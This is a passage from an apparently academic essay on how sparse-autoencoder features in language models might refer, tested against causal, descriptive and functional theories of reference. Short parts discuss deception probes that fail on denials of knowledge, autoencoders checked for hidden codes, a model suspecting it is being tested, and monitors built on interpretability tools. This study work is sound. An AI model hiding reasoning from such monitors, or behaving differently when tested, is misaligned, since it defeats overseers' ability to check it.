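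Cappelen and Dever complain, however, that existing accounts of these relations are built around humans. SmartCredit never points at a sample, and it has no intention to refer to anything or to use a term as its programmers did. They conclude that philosophers have mistaken features of human life for requirements on reference, not that SmartCredit's outputs are meaningless. They think philosophers need a more abstract account that also covers machines.

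In their proposal, training takes the place of the first naming. Programmers collect past cases and label each one "high risk" or "low risk". A scoring function compares the network's outputs with these labels, and the training procedure adjusts the network to improve its score. SmartCredit's output then refers to the property of being high risk because training scored it against that property.

The details soon cause trouble. Suppose a programmer mislabels three people, A, B and C, among thousands. The network might refer to being high risk, as the programmer intended, or to "being high risk or being A, B or C", which is what the labelled people actually have in common. The choice of scoring function could matter as well. If the network gives probability $p$ to "high risk" for a person who is in fact high risk, two common penalties for the error are

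$$\text{Brier} = 2(1-p)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\log_{10} p$$

Lowering $p$ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the Brier penalty by less than 2%, from 1.960 to 1.996, but raises the log loss by half, from 2 to 3. Training with log loss therefore discourages extreme errors more strongly. If the network makes such errors mainly about bitcoin speculators, one version of the theory might imply that it refers to high-risk people, and another that it refers to speculators together with high-risk people who don't speculate.

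Cappelen and Dever would choose the version that gives us, the people interpreting the network, the most knowledge. Oddly, the best version can then depend on how many speculators there are and whether the bank lends to them, so two banks running the same network might have to say that it refers to different things. That may be acceptable for a credit score, which exists to serve a bank, but it is less attractive if we want to discover what a feature already referred to.

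The proposal also doesn't cover features as it stands. Cappelen and Dever discuss a network's outputs and leave its internal states for later, as a harder problem. Programmers labelled SmartCredit's cases by risk, but nobody labelled passages as being about the Golden Gate Bridge when training Claude 3 Sonnet. The model was trained to predict text, and the feature formed because it helped with that, so it wasn't anchored to any labelled property.

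### Whether features can borrow reference from words

A language model's outputs are words that people have long used, which suggests a simpler answer for them. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) imagine ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. A logic student, Luke, texts the same sentence after reading it in a very short article. Gödel proved this, so Luke's claim is false, and it is the only substantial thing he believes about Peano. Luke has still referred to Peano, and the ants have referred to nobody, because only Luke's word has a history that leads back to Peano.

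Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model may pick up a word's reference along with the word, because the strings it learns from came from people who were using the words to refer. This is their answer to people who think models are like the ants because they learn only from strings of symbols. They disagree with Cappelen and Dever's claim that the existing accounts are unsuitable for machines. But they leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the way that Luke does, which might require at least a minimal intention to use words as others use them.

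In 2025 Ostertag replied, in *Language Models and Externalism*, that history alone can't fix the reference even of human words. To explain why "water" refers to H₂O, we have to explain why it doesn't refer to something else. History can explain why it doesn't refer to the similar liquid in Putnam's thought experiment, which no one on Earth has encountered, but not why it doesn't refer to oxygen. Every sample of water contains oxygen, so a causal chain that leads back to water also leads back to oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't help, since they mean different things by "water" in different experiments. Ostertag also points out that Kripke's account requires each speaker to intend to keep the earlier reference, and doubts that models can form that intention. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that they don't need to, because training can preserve the reference of names and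 many general terms even if a model has no mental states.

The oxygen example is a form of the *qua* problem, which the first people to use the word "water" already faced. However they solved it, later speakers don't have to solve it again. Raatikainen notes that on Devitt and Sterelny's account, people who borrow a word needn't even associate it with the right general category. Ostertag therefore has a strong case against the claim that history alone fixes reference, but a weaker one against the claim that models can borrow a reference people have already fixed. The remaining dispute is whether a model counts as a borrower.

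This work is about words, so applying it to features is an inference. A model that writes "Peano" is repeating a word that people already used for Peano, but nobody used the model's features before it did, so the features have no earlier reference to inherit. They are still causally connected to the world through the training text. The bridge caused people to write about it, and their writing shaped the feature. But this is the simple causal test again, and Ostertag's objection applies in full, because the same texts are also causally connected to the bridge's towers, to suspension bridges in general and to the word "bridge".

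Internal states might still help determine what a borrowed word refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen consider a model that writes "Kim won't eat the kiwi", where "kiwi" could mean the fruit or the bird. They cite earlier work on the language model BERT, in which the activations for different senses of a word fell into separate groups. In this way, a feature could select one of the referents that "kiwi" already has without inheriting a referent itself.

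### Tracing a component to its training data

On the formation reading, we need to know which training texts produced a feature. The most direct method would be to remove some texts, train the model again and see what changes, but this is too expensive to repeat for every text. *Influence functions* estimate the result instead. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapted them to single components of a model. They estimate the influence of a training sample $z$ as

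$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

Here $L(z)$ is the model's prediction error on the sample, and $f$ measures how well the component does its job. $\nabla$ gives the direction in which each quantity rises fastest as the component's weights change, and $H$ describes how the error curves in different directions. A sample has a high score if training on it would push the weights in a direction that makes the component do its job better.

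Chen and colleagues mainly studied *induction heads*, components that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and then "A" again, the head makes "B" more likely. They used four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then checked their estimates by retraining the models over the period in which the heads form. Removing the highest-scoring samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads' formation, and duplicating those samples sped it up. Doing the same with an equal number of random samples had little effect.

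Many of the most influential samples were repetitive XML and LaTeX code, database entries and strings of gibberish. The natural interpretation is that these texts helped form the induction heads because they contain a lot of repetition, and that the heads respond to repetition wherever it occurs. In support of this, Chen and colleagues found that artificial samples copying only the repetitive structure raised the heads' scores by about 10% to 16%. A simple causal test would give the much less natural answer that the heads are about XML and gibberish. It could likewise imply that a coffee feature is about recipes if, for example, recipes had the most influence on it.

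These experiments also found nothing like a first naming. The models with samples removed eventually developed induction heads about as strong as those in the other models, and the heads kept developing even when Chen and colleagues masked 95% of the samples at random for part of training. The influential samples changed how quickly the heads formed, but the heads didn't depend on any small set of them. If features form in the same way, we can't find out what a feature refers to by examining one particular sample.

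An induction head is a mechanism and may not refer to anything, so the comparison is imperfect. Chen and colleagues also applied their method to SAE features, but only in preliminary work with illustrative examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) goes further and traces the activity of a chosen probe direction or SAE feature to the training data. For larger models, researchers may have to give up estimating causes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that the calculation with $H$ was not feasible at its scale, so it looks for training passages that resemble the output instead. Those passages may have had no part in producing the output.

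Even a correct estimate of influence applies to a whole training example, not to the aspect of it that mattered. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) tries to solve this by linking a prediction to particular regions of the training images. This could show that a model learned from the tiger and not from the grass behind it. But the region that shows a tiger also shows a feline and a mammal, so the *qua* problem remains. Retraining could provide more evidence. If researchers retrained the model without any passages about tea and cola and the "coffee" feature formed as before, caffeine would become a less likely referent.

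### Following features through training

Other researchers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and compare the features they contain. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut did this in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) with three language models of about a billion parameters each. They used a *crosscoder*, a kind of SAE that learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. Theirs had 16,384 items. They then estimated how much each item helped the model to choose the right verb for a subject, as in "the women are" and not "the women is". If $E_c$ is an item's estimated effect at checkpoint $c$, its share of importance there is

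$$\text{share}_c = \frac{|E_c|}{\sum_k |E_k|}$$

The model Pythia-1B improved from about chance to over 90% on this task between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Its features continued to change long afterwards:

| What the feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
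| "man", sometimes inside words such as "manned" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Features for particular strings of letters tended to lose importance, and features for grammatical classes gained it. The "man" feature is active on "manned aircraft" as well as "the man in charge", which suggests that it responds to the letters and doesn't refer to men. A feature in the multilingual model BLOOM is more likely to be about something beyond the text. It is active for words meaning "boss" in English, French, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish. Several of these words look alike, such as "chief" and "chefe", but the Hindi word is in a different script, so shared spelling can't be the whole explanation. The feature could be about bosses, or about a group of words that are translations of one another.

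Bayazit and colleagues add that their labels are partly subjective and that their estimates of $E_c$ don't guarantee a causal effect. They also warn against treating such features as stable, human-like concepts.

The crosscoder also gives each item a single activity level on a piece of text, shared by all the checkpoints. It can therefore show that an item became more or less important, but not that it first responded to the letters "man" and later to men. To see that change, researchers need separate activity levels for each checkpoint, and they must decide which features to treat as the same across checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that matching separately trained SAEs is error-prone, because SAEs that start from different random values learn partly different features. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) starts each SAE from the one for the previous checkpoint,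 which makes features easier to follow.

Speakers connect the uses of a word by intending to keep using it as before. For features, researchers have to make this connection themselves, and they could arrive at a different history for the same feature if they used a different matching method.

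## The descriptive test and its combination with the causal one

Raatikainen denied that "phlogiston" refers to oxygen because the word meant something like "the substance given off in burning", and a fire takes oxygen in. This reasoning belongs to *descriptivism*, the view that a term refers to whatever fits the description its users associate with it. Descriptivists can easily explain how a term fails to refer, because there may be nothing that fits the description. They have more trouble saying how much of what people believe about a thing belongs in the description.

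### Lewis's method

The American philosopher David Lewis gave descriptivism an exact form in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). A new theory usually contains a few new words and many old ones that people already understood. The old words don't have to be about observations. They only have to be older than the theory. For a theory with one new term, $t$, the method has four steps:

1. Write everything the theory claims as one long sentence, $T[t]$.
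2. Replace the new term with a variable wherever it occurs, which gives $T[x]$.
3. Keep the meanings of the old words fixed, and ask what in the world makes $T[x]$ true.
4. If exactly one thing does, the term refers to it. Otherwise the term refers to nothing.

In symbols, the term refers only if

$$\exists y\,\forall x\,(T[x] \leftrightarrow x = y)$$

which means that one thing, and only one, fills the role. If a theory introduces several terms at once, each gets its own variable, and we look for a set of things that fill all the roles together. Lewis elsewhere compares this to a detective's story about three unnamed conspirators, X, Y and Z. If the story is true of just one trio, we know who X, Y and Z are.

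For phlogiston, a short version of $T[x]$ might be: "$x$ is a substance in fuels and metals. It leaves them when they burn or turn to calx. A metal is its calx plus $x$. Charcoal turns a calx back into metal by giving it $x$." Oxygen combines with fuels and metals rather than leaving them, and metals have no hydrogen to give off. Electrons fit the description better, since a metal loses electrons to oxygen when it turns to calx, and charcoal supplies electrons to the metal in a calx. But the electrons the metal loses stay in the calx, attached to the oxygen, so a metal is not its calx plus electrons. The term refers to nothing because nothing fits the description.

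Lewis agrees, and says that the phlogiston theory comes nowhere near being true of anything. The word "near" matters because the method as stated is too strict. One false claim in a theory would stop its terms from referring. Lewis therefore suggests that a term might refer to whatever comes closest to filling the role, if it comes close enough. We could treat a slightly weaker theory as the one that introduced the term, and count the rest as further claims about the same thing. He then sets this complication aside, but a defender of phlogiston could use it. If we drop the claim that a metal is its calx plus phlogiston, electrons fit much of what remains.

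### Too much description or too little

A longer description lowers the risk that several things fit it but raises the risk that nothing does. Lewis makes this point about stronger and weaker theories, and both risks have caused trouble for descriptivists.

Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, explains the problem with long descriptions. If a cluster of beliefs determines what a term refers to, and a scientific revolution changes most of the cluster, the term then refers to something else. The old and new theories are about different things, so they don't disagree. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, famously drew a conclusion of this kind, but most scientific realists want to say that later physicists learned more about the same electrons.

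Little of a long description may survive later discoveries, as the example of the electron shows. Hao writes in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that early experimenters firmly believed an electron has a definite position and momentum at all times, a fixed mass and a fixed charge. Quantum mechanics ruled out the first belief, and quantum field theory made the fixed mass and charge controversial. In relativistic versions of the theory, physicists can't assume that electrons are strictly localised or countable. If the description had included all these beliefs, "electron" would have referred to nothing.

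Short descriptions have the opposite fault. "Whatever causes burning" fits oxygen, and "whatever carries light" fits more than one thing.

Putnam proposed a middle course in which, when a speaker's description turns out to be false, we give the speaker the benefit of the doubt and assume that he or she would accept a reasonable correction. Niels Bohr's early description of electrons was wrong, but he later corrected it, so he had been talking about electrons all along. Putnam thought that no reasonable correction would make the description of phlogiston fit oxygen. Hao accepts both verdicts but objects that Putnam gives no criterion for a reasonable correction. Cummiskey proposes replacing the strict description with a guiding metaphor, so that a term refers if later research finds something roughly like what the metaphor suggests. But "roughly like" is as vague as Lewis's "close enough".

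### Psillos's three conditions

Stathis Psillos combined the two tests in a book of 1999 and revised the result in *Causal descriptivism and the reference of theoretical terms* (2012). On this view, a cause has to fit a description of how it produces its effects. Rivat reconstructs the account as three conditions. A term refers to a thing $x$ if:

- **Causal link.** People introduced or used the term to pick out a cause of certain observed phenomena, and $x$ is such a cause.
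- **Satisfaction.** $x$ fits the core description that the theory attaches to the term, meaning whatever a thing must be like to play that causal role.
- **Tracking.** The core description captures the properties that make $x$ the kind of thing it is and that the theory cannot do without when it explains the phenomena.

The first condition lets successive theories refer to the same thing even if they disagree about it, and the other two allow for terms that refer to nothing. Oxygen meets the first condition for "phlogiston" because it helps cause flames, but it fails the second because the theory gave phlogiston a different role in burning from the one oxygen plays.

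Psillos reaches the opposite verdict on the ether. Physicists needed it to carry light waves at a finite speed and to hold their energy as they travelled, and the electromagnetic field does both. Psillos concludes that "ether" referred to the field, and that physicists were wrong about what it was made of. This verdict depends on leaving the ether's mechanical structure out of the core description, and Rivat disagrees with leaving it out.

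Psillos thinks the most serious problem for the account is how much description to include. He answers that scientists generally take care to attach enough description to a term to identify its referent, but not so much that the term couldn't survive a change of theory. Hao replies that this didn't happen with electrons, since the properties scientists attached most firmly included ones that later physicists gave up. She proposes including details of the experiment in the description. Priestley misdescribed his gas, but chemists can still make oxygen by heating the calx of mercury as he did, so a description of what the gas did in that apparatus remains true. She adds that experimental success isn't enough for reference, because the theory must also get something right about the causes at work in the experiment.

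### Rivat's limit on range

Rivat objects that Psillos's account makes reference too easy in some cases and too hard in others. His example of the first is the ether, and his example of the second is gravity. Newton's gravitational force acts instantly at a distance, while in Einstein's general relativity gravity is the curvature of space-time, and its effects take time to spread. The core descriptions contradict each other, so they can't both be true of one thing without some restriction. Yet near the Earth, where the curvature is slight, it seems right to say that Newton's term referred to something real.

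Psillos's conditions also don't determine the scale at which to look for a referent. Galileo used "heaviness" for whatever makes bodies fall. The cause could be a property of the falling body, a force between the body and the Earth, or the curvature of space-time around both. The *qua* problem that arose for tigers and felines arises here for candidates at different scales.

Rivat's solution is to find the range of circumstances in which the theory makes accurate predictions, and to look for the referent only there. He keeps the three conditions, but we must be able to specify the cause within that range, and the core description must apply within it.

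His main example is the atomic nucleus. In the early 1910s, Ernest Rutherford had to explain why some of the positively charged particles that his colleagues fired at thin metal foils bounced back. Electrons were too light to turn them around. Rutherford concluded that each atom has a small, heavy, charged centre, and the energy of the particles gave a limit on its size. A particle of charge $2e$ heading straight for a centre of charge $Ze$ stops when electrical repulsion has used up its kinetic energy $E$:

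$$E = \frac{1}{4\pi\varepsilon_0}\,\frac{2Ze^2}{d}$$

Here $d$ is the closest the particle gets to the charged centre, $e$ is the size of an electron's charge and $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant. For gold ($Z = 79$) and a particle with an energy of 5 million electronvolts, $d$ is about $4.5 \times 10^{-14}$ metres, about three thousand times smaller than the radius of the atom. If particles that come this close still scatter as though from a point, the charged centre must be smaller than $d$, but we learn nothing from the experiment about its interior.

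On Rivat's account, "atomic nucleus" therefore referred to a compact, massive, charged part of the atom. It did not refer to individual neutrons, which the experiment could not have detected. Describing the nucleus as a point made calculation easier but did not help determine what the term referred to. When physicists later found protons and neutrons inside nuclei, and then quarks inside those, they did not have to conclude that Rutherford's term had referred to nothing.

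Physicists can sometimes estimate a theory's range before a better theory arrives. Rivat shows how with Galileo's law that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate $g$. Suppose we suspect that the law fails at great heights. We can add every correction that might matter as the height $z$ approaches some unknown limit $z_0$:

$$\text{acceleration} = -g\left(1 + a_1\frac{z}{z_0} + a_2\frac{z^2}{z_0^2} + \dots\right)$$

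The corrections become tiny when $z$ is much smaller than $z_0$, whatever the coefficients $a_1$, $a_2$ and so on stand for. Here $z_0$ is the radius of the Earth, and at a height of 10 kilometres the correction is only about 0.3%. A future theory of gravity can therefore change the law very little near the ground. Rivat takes this as a reason to expect that terms restricted to such a range will keep their referents.

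But Galileo could make accurate predictions near the ground and still be wrong about what heaviness is. He thought of it as a quality inside a body, while Newton thought of gravity as a relation between two bodies. To reconcile them, Rivat has to reinterpret Newton's force, near the ground, as a property of the falling body alone. He calls this plausible but admits that many details are missing. Rivat's restriction works better for Rutherford, who described the nucleus without claiming much about what it is.

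### Labels written by another model

Interpretability researchers also match descriptions to hidden causes, on a far larger scale. An SAE can have millions of items, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models to write the labels. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a widely used procedure in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023):

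1. Run the model on a large body of text, record how active the feature is on each token, and collect passages where it is most active.
2. Show some of these passages to a second language model with the activity marked, and ask it to write a label.
3. Give a language model the label and some passages without the activity marked, and ask it to predict the activity on each token.
4. Compare the predicted activities $p_i$ with the real ones $a_i$ by calculating their correlation:

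$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)(a_i-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2 \, \sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}}$$

Here $\bar p$ and $\bar a$ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activity, and 0 means they don't track it at all. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Only a little over 1,000 of the labels scored 0.8 or more. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers turned to SAEs.

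EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has described a more demanding test for SAE labels. A language model would predict the activity of every SAE feature from its label, and researchers would put the activations reconstructed from those predictions back into the original model. If the labels captured everything that mattered, the model would behave almost exactly as before. One obstacle is that SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly even from the real feature activity, so perfect labels would still change the model's behaviour somewhat.

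A correlation score depends heavily on which passages researchers use. Suppose a feature is active for drinks that contain caffeine, and we compare two labels for it on six passages. The numbers are invented.

| Passage about | Real activity | Predicted from "coffee" | Predicted from "drinks with caffeine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espresso | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Instant coffee | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Football | 0 | 0 | 0 |
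| Tax law | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tea | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Decaffeinated coffee | 0 | 10 | 0 |

On the first four passages, both labels make the same predictions and score 0.997. Adding passages about tea and decaffeinated coffee lowers the score for "coffee" to 0.41, while "drinks with caffeine" still scores 0.99. In Lewis's terms, more than one thing fills the role that the first four passages describe.

A feature's label differs from "phlogiston" in a more basic way. On a descriptive test, the chemists' own description determined what "phlogiston" referred to, so the word failed to refer when nothing fitted. A feature's label is the interpreter's description, and the model may contain nothing like it. If the label scores badly, researchers write a new one without changing the feature. A low score therefore doesn't show that the feature refers to nothing, and a high score shows only that the label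 predicts the feature's activity on the passages tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates locating a representation in a model from saying what it means. Researchers can measure a feature and intervene on it without an adequate description of what it represents.

### Descriptions from the model's own relations

A description that comes from the model would be a closer parallel to the chemists' description. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill suggest where to look for such a description. They argue that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning through *conceptual role*, the way internal states relate to one another. Part of the conceptual role of "coffee", for example, is its connection to drinking, mornings and staying awake. On their view, we have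 to examine how a model's states are related to find out what they mean. We can't find this out from the model's architecture, training data or training objective.

Piantadosi and Hill defend a kind of meaning that doesn't depend on reference, but Lewis's method offers a way to identify referents from roles. Neither work applies that method to features, so doing so is our own inference. We would write down how the features affect one another, replace the name of each feature's supposed referent with a variable, and ask what things in the world are related in a corresponding way.

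If the description mentions only relations between features, far too many things will fit it. A pattern in which one item is linked to three others could correspond to coffee and its uses, or to a railway station and its neighbours. John Winnie had raised a similar objection by proving that scientific theories can't have only one realization. Lewis replied that the proof allows the meanings of some old words to change between realizations, and that it doesn't apply if those meanings stay fixed.

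A language model's inputs and outputs consist of words that people already understand, which makes them comparable to old words. A description of a feature could therefore include the facts that it becomes active on "espresso" and "Kaffee" and that raising it makes "cup" more likely. These facts rule out railway stations but not every alternative, because the two thinkers in Putnam's thought experiment about water share all their conceptual roles and still refer to different liquids. A descriptive test based on conceptual role therefore still needs a causal link, as Psillos's does. It also needs a settled list of features to relate to one another, which researchers may not have.

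### Turning activations into text

Some newer tools use the model itself, or a copy of it, to produce the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. They train one copy, the verbalizer, to turn an activation vector $h$ into a few paragraphs of text. They train the other, the reconstructor, to turn the text back into a vector $\hat h$. The text describes the whole activation vector and not one feature. Training rewards the pair for making $\hat h$ close to $h$, and the researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

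$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h-\hat h\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation vector, so always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

These scores measure how well the reconstructor can recover the vector from an explanation, not whether the explanation is true. On classification questions with known answers, the explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 led to the right answer 83% of the time at the start of this training and 86% at the end. The explanations also made many false claims about the passage the model was reading, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. For one passage about Korean historical records, an explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were true more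 often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than others.

The explanations have some connection to what the model does next. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers edited the explanation of its activations, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusting the related words. They turned both versions back into vectors and steered the model with the difference. The model then stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and often ended it with "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time.

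A separate experiment gives a stronger reason for caution. Before the main training, researchers teach the verbalizer to write by showing it another model's guesses about what the activations contain. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced these guesses with implausible statements, using the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as one with a normal start, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Very different texts can therefore support reconstruction about equally well, much as several things can fill the same role in a theory.

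Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing their explanations, reordering them and translating them into French. These changes worsened reconstruction only slightly, which suggests that the content of the text carries the information rather than its exact wording. But a verbalizer that consistently described the wrong topic would pass the same check. If it always wrote about ships when the activations concerned coffee, the reconstructor could learn the pairing, and a French translation of the text about ships would work just as well.

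The *Jacobian lens* doesn't need a second model to write anything. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces it as a way to find the words that an activation vector tends to make the model say, now or later. The researchers measure how a small change to the activations at layer $\ell$ would change the final layer, and average this effect over a thousand prompts to get a matrix $J_\ell$. They then read out scores for every token in the model's vocabulary:

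$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its last activations into scores for the next token. "Norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

The basic lens covers only concepts that the model can express as a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to text positions that distort the average. Their version groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor results, and it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

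Both tools' descriptions depend more on the model than ordinary labels do, but neither tool establishes what the activations refer to. The lens shows which words a pattern promotes, but a pattern can promote "cup" because it is about coffee rather than cups. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that turning activations into text is proving practical and that Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools. He adds that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

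### Giving a label a range

Rivat writes about physics, but we can infer from his restriction that the kinds of input researchers have tested should limit both how specific a feature's label is and how widely it applies. After the first four passages in the table, we could say that the feature distinguishes passages about coffee from passages about football and tax law. We could call it a caffeine feature only after testing passages about tea and decaffeinated coffee, and only for passages similar to the ones tested.

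Under this rule, "deceptive characters in role-play" would have been a suitable label for the deception directions that Al Zami and colleagues tested. That label doesn't cover the denials of knowledge on which the directions failed.

The rule also limits what we can conclude from the accuracy of natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check claims about the text a model was reading against the text itself, but they had no equivalent check for claims about what the model believed. They found indirect support for one claim about belief, that a model suspects it is being tested, because it appeared more often in the autoencoder's output during tests than during ordinary use. That result doesn't show how reliable the autoencoder's claims about other beliefs are.

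Rutherford could put his range on a scale of energy or distance, but texts differ in language, topic, length, style and much else, so researchers have to decide which differences matter. Rivat expects this difficulty outside physics, and he defines the range for phlogiston by the types of substance and reaction that chemists had studied. Physicists can also use the corrections to Galileo's law to estimate where it will start to fail, but researchers have no similar way to estimate this for a label. A label might work on every recipe and restaurant review in English but fail on a chemistry paper.

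A label may also be accurate well beyond the inputs anyone has tried. Rivat distinguishes the range over which a theory is accurate from the part of that range scientists have checked, and only the checked part depends on their evidence. Developers who use a "deception" probe on a new kind of conversation are assuming that its label is accurate beyond the conversations they have checked. They may be right, but a high score on the old conversations doesn't show that they are.

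## The functional test: what the model uses the feature for

Under the functional test, what a feature refers to depends on how later parts of the model use it and why training kept it. The feature refers to whatever it has the function of tracking. If the rest of the model doesn't use a feature, it has no function and so refers to nothing by this test, even if a label predicts its activity on every passage anyone has tried. Philosophers first developed this approach for animals and call it *teleosemantics*, from the Greek word for purpose.

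### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps its tongue at small dark things that move past it. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described nerve fibres in the frog's eye that respond to such things. These are usually flies, but a frog will also snap at a small lead pellet, which looks like a mistake. The fibres respond to the pellet much as they respond to a fly, so if we judge what they track by correlation alone, they track "flies or pellets" and neither response counts as an error.

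Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a horse in poor light triggering the brain state that dogs usually trigger. We need some reason other than correlation to call this an error, as we do with the feature that responds to coffee and chicory.

In the 1980s Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske looked for the reason in the state's function. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) illustrates this idea with the heart. Animals have hearts today because hearts kept their ancestors alive by pumping blood. Pumping blood is therefore a heart's function, even if the heart has stopped. Hearts also make a noise, but the noise didn't help animals survive, so making it is not their function. Likewise, frogs have their fibres because the fibres helped earlier frogs eat. Swallowing pellets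 didn't help those frogs survive, so a response to a pellet is an error.

Philosophers who accept this much still disagree about what the frog's state represents.

| What the state represents | Reason for thinking so | Response to a lead pellet | Response to an edible beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | The things that fed past frogs were mostly flies | Error | Error |
| Food | The parts of the frog that use the signal succeed only if the tongue catches food | Error | Correct |
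| A small dark moving thing | The eye helps the frog to eat by responding to size, darkness and movement | Correct | Correct |

Millikan argues that the frog's signal represents food, because she looks at the systems that use the signal. Karen Neander argues that it represents a small dark moving thing, which fits the way biologists explain how such animals see. On her view the signal can still be wrong, for instance if it occurs when nothing is there, but it isn't wrong when a small dark moving pellet triggers it. Fodor doubted that natural selection could settle what the signal represents, because where all the small dark moving things are flies, a frog that catches one also catches the other.

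Nicholas Shea replies that the two properties explain different things. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) sets out his argument. Frogs kept the habit of snapping because the things they caught were flies, or were nutritious. The small size and black color of those things didn't help any frog survive. This rules out "small dark thing" but leaves both "fly" and "food".

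Researchers who want to know what a feature is for have a similar choice, though extending the frog example to features is an inference. If they look at what activates a coffee feature, as Neander looks at the eye, they will find particular words in particular contexts, which favours the view that the feature refers to the word. If they look at what later layers do with the feature, as Millikan looks at the tongue and stomach, they may find that it helps the model answer questions about the drink, which favours the view that it refers to the drink.

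### A copy with no history

If functions come from history, then two systems that are exactly alike inside can differ in what they represent. Donald Davidson illustrated this in 1987 with a story in which lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man who behaves just as the man does. But Swampman's brain states have no history of selection, so on Millikan's theory they have no functions and represent nothing. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, because Swampman can apparently hold a conversation about coffee.

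Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the same conclusion for a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random starting values happen to equal those of a fully trained one. They argue that nothing about the swamp model makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. But it could soon acquire functions if someone trained it further. Shea similarly says that Swampman begins to represent things after learning from feedback for a while.

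Any ablation or steering experiment would give the same result on a trained model and on its swamp twin, whose identical weights arose by chance. If only one of them has features that refer, then no experiment on a finished model can establish reference without some knowledge of how the model came about. Swamp models will never occur in practice, and an ordinary copy of a trained model isn't one, because its weights still come from the original's training.

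We could avoid this by dropping history and looking only at present use. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together are enough for an internal state $R$ of a system to represent something, $z$:

- $R$ carries information about $z$.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to $z$, so that small changes in circumstances don't spoil the behaviour.
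- $R$ plays a causal part in producing that behaviour.

The first condition is weak. The information is the amount by which knowing $z$ reduces uncertainty about $R$,

$$I(R,z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z)$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty, and any amount above zero will do. The other conditions do most of the work. A street map carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but drivers don't use the map to do anything about ink, so it doesn't represent the ink.

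A swamp model could meet all four conditions. But a feature that responds to both coffee and chicory could meet them whether we take it to represent coffee or coffee-or-chicory, and its response to chicory is a mistake only if it represents coffee. Yetman deliberately leaves open how a state gets its particular content, and does not require that the state could misrepresent. The conditions are therefore useful for showing that a feature represents something, but to find out what it represents, we still need selection or some replacement for it.

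### How training could select a feature

A language model's first stage of training, *pre-training*, adjusts its weights to predict each token $x_t$ from the tokens before it. It minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

which is large when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually came next. Internal patterns that lower this quantity tend to survive, so it is reasonable to say that they have the function of helping to predict text. The difficulty is that text is all the formula mentions. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the model's proximate function, and give two arguments that its internal states can also acquire functions that concern the world.

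Their first argument is about later training. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, ask people which is better, and adjust the model to favour answers of the better kind. One common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

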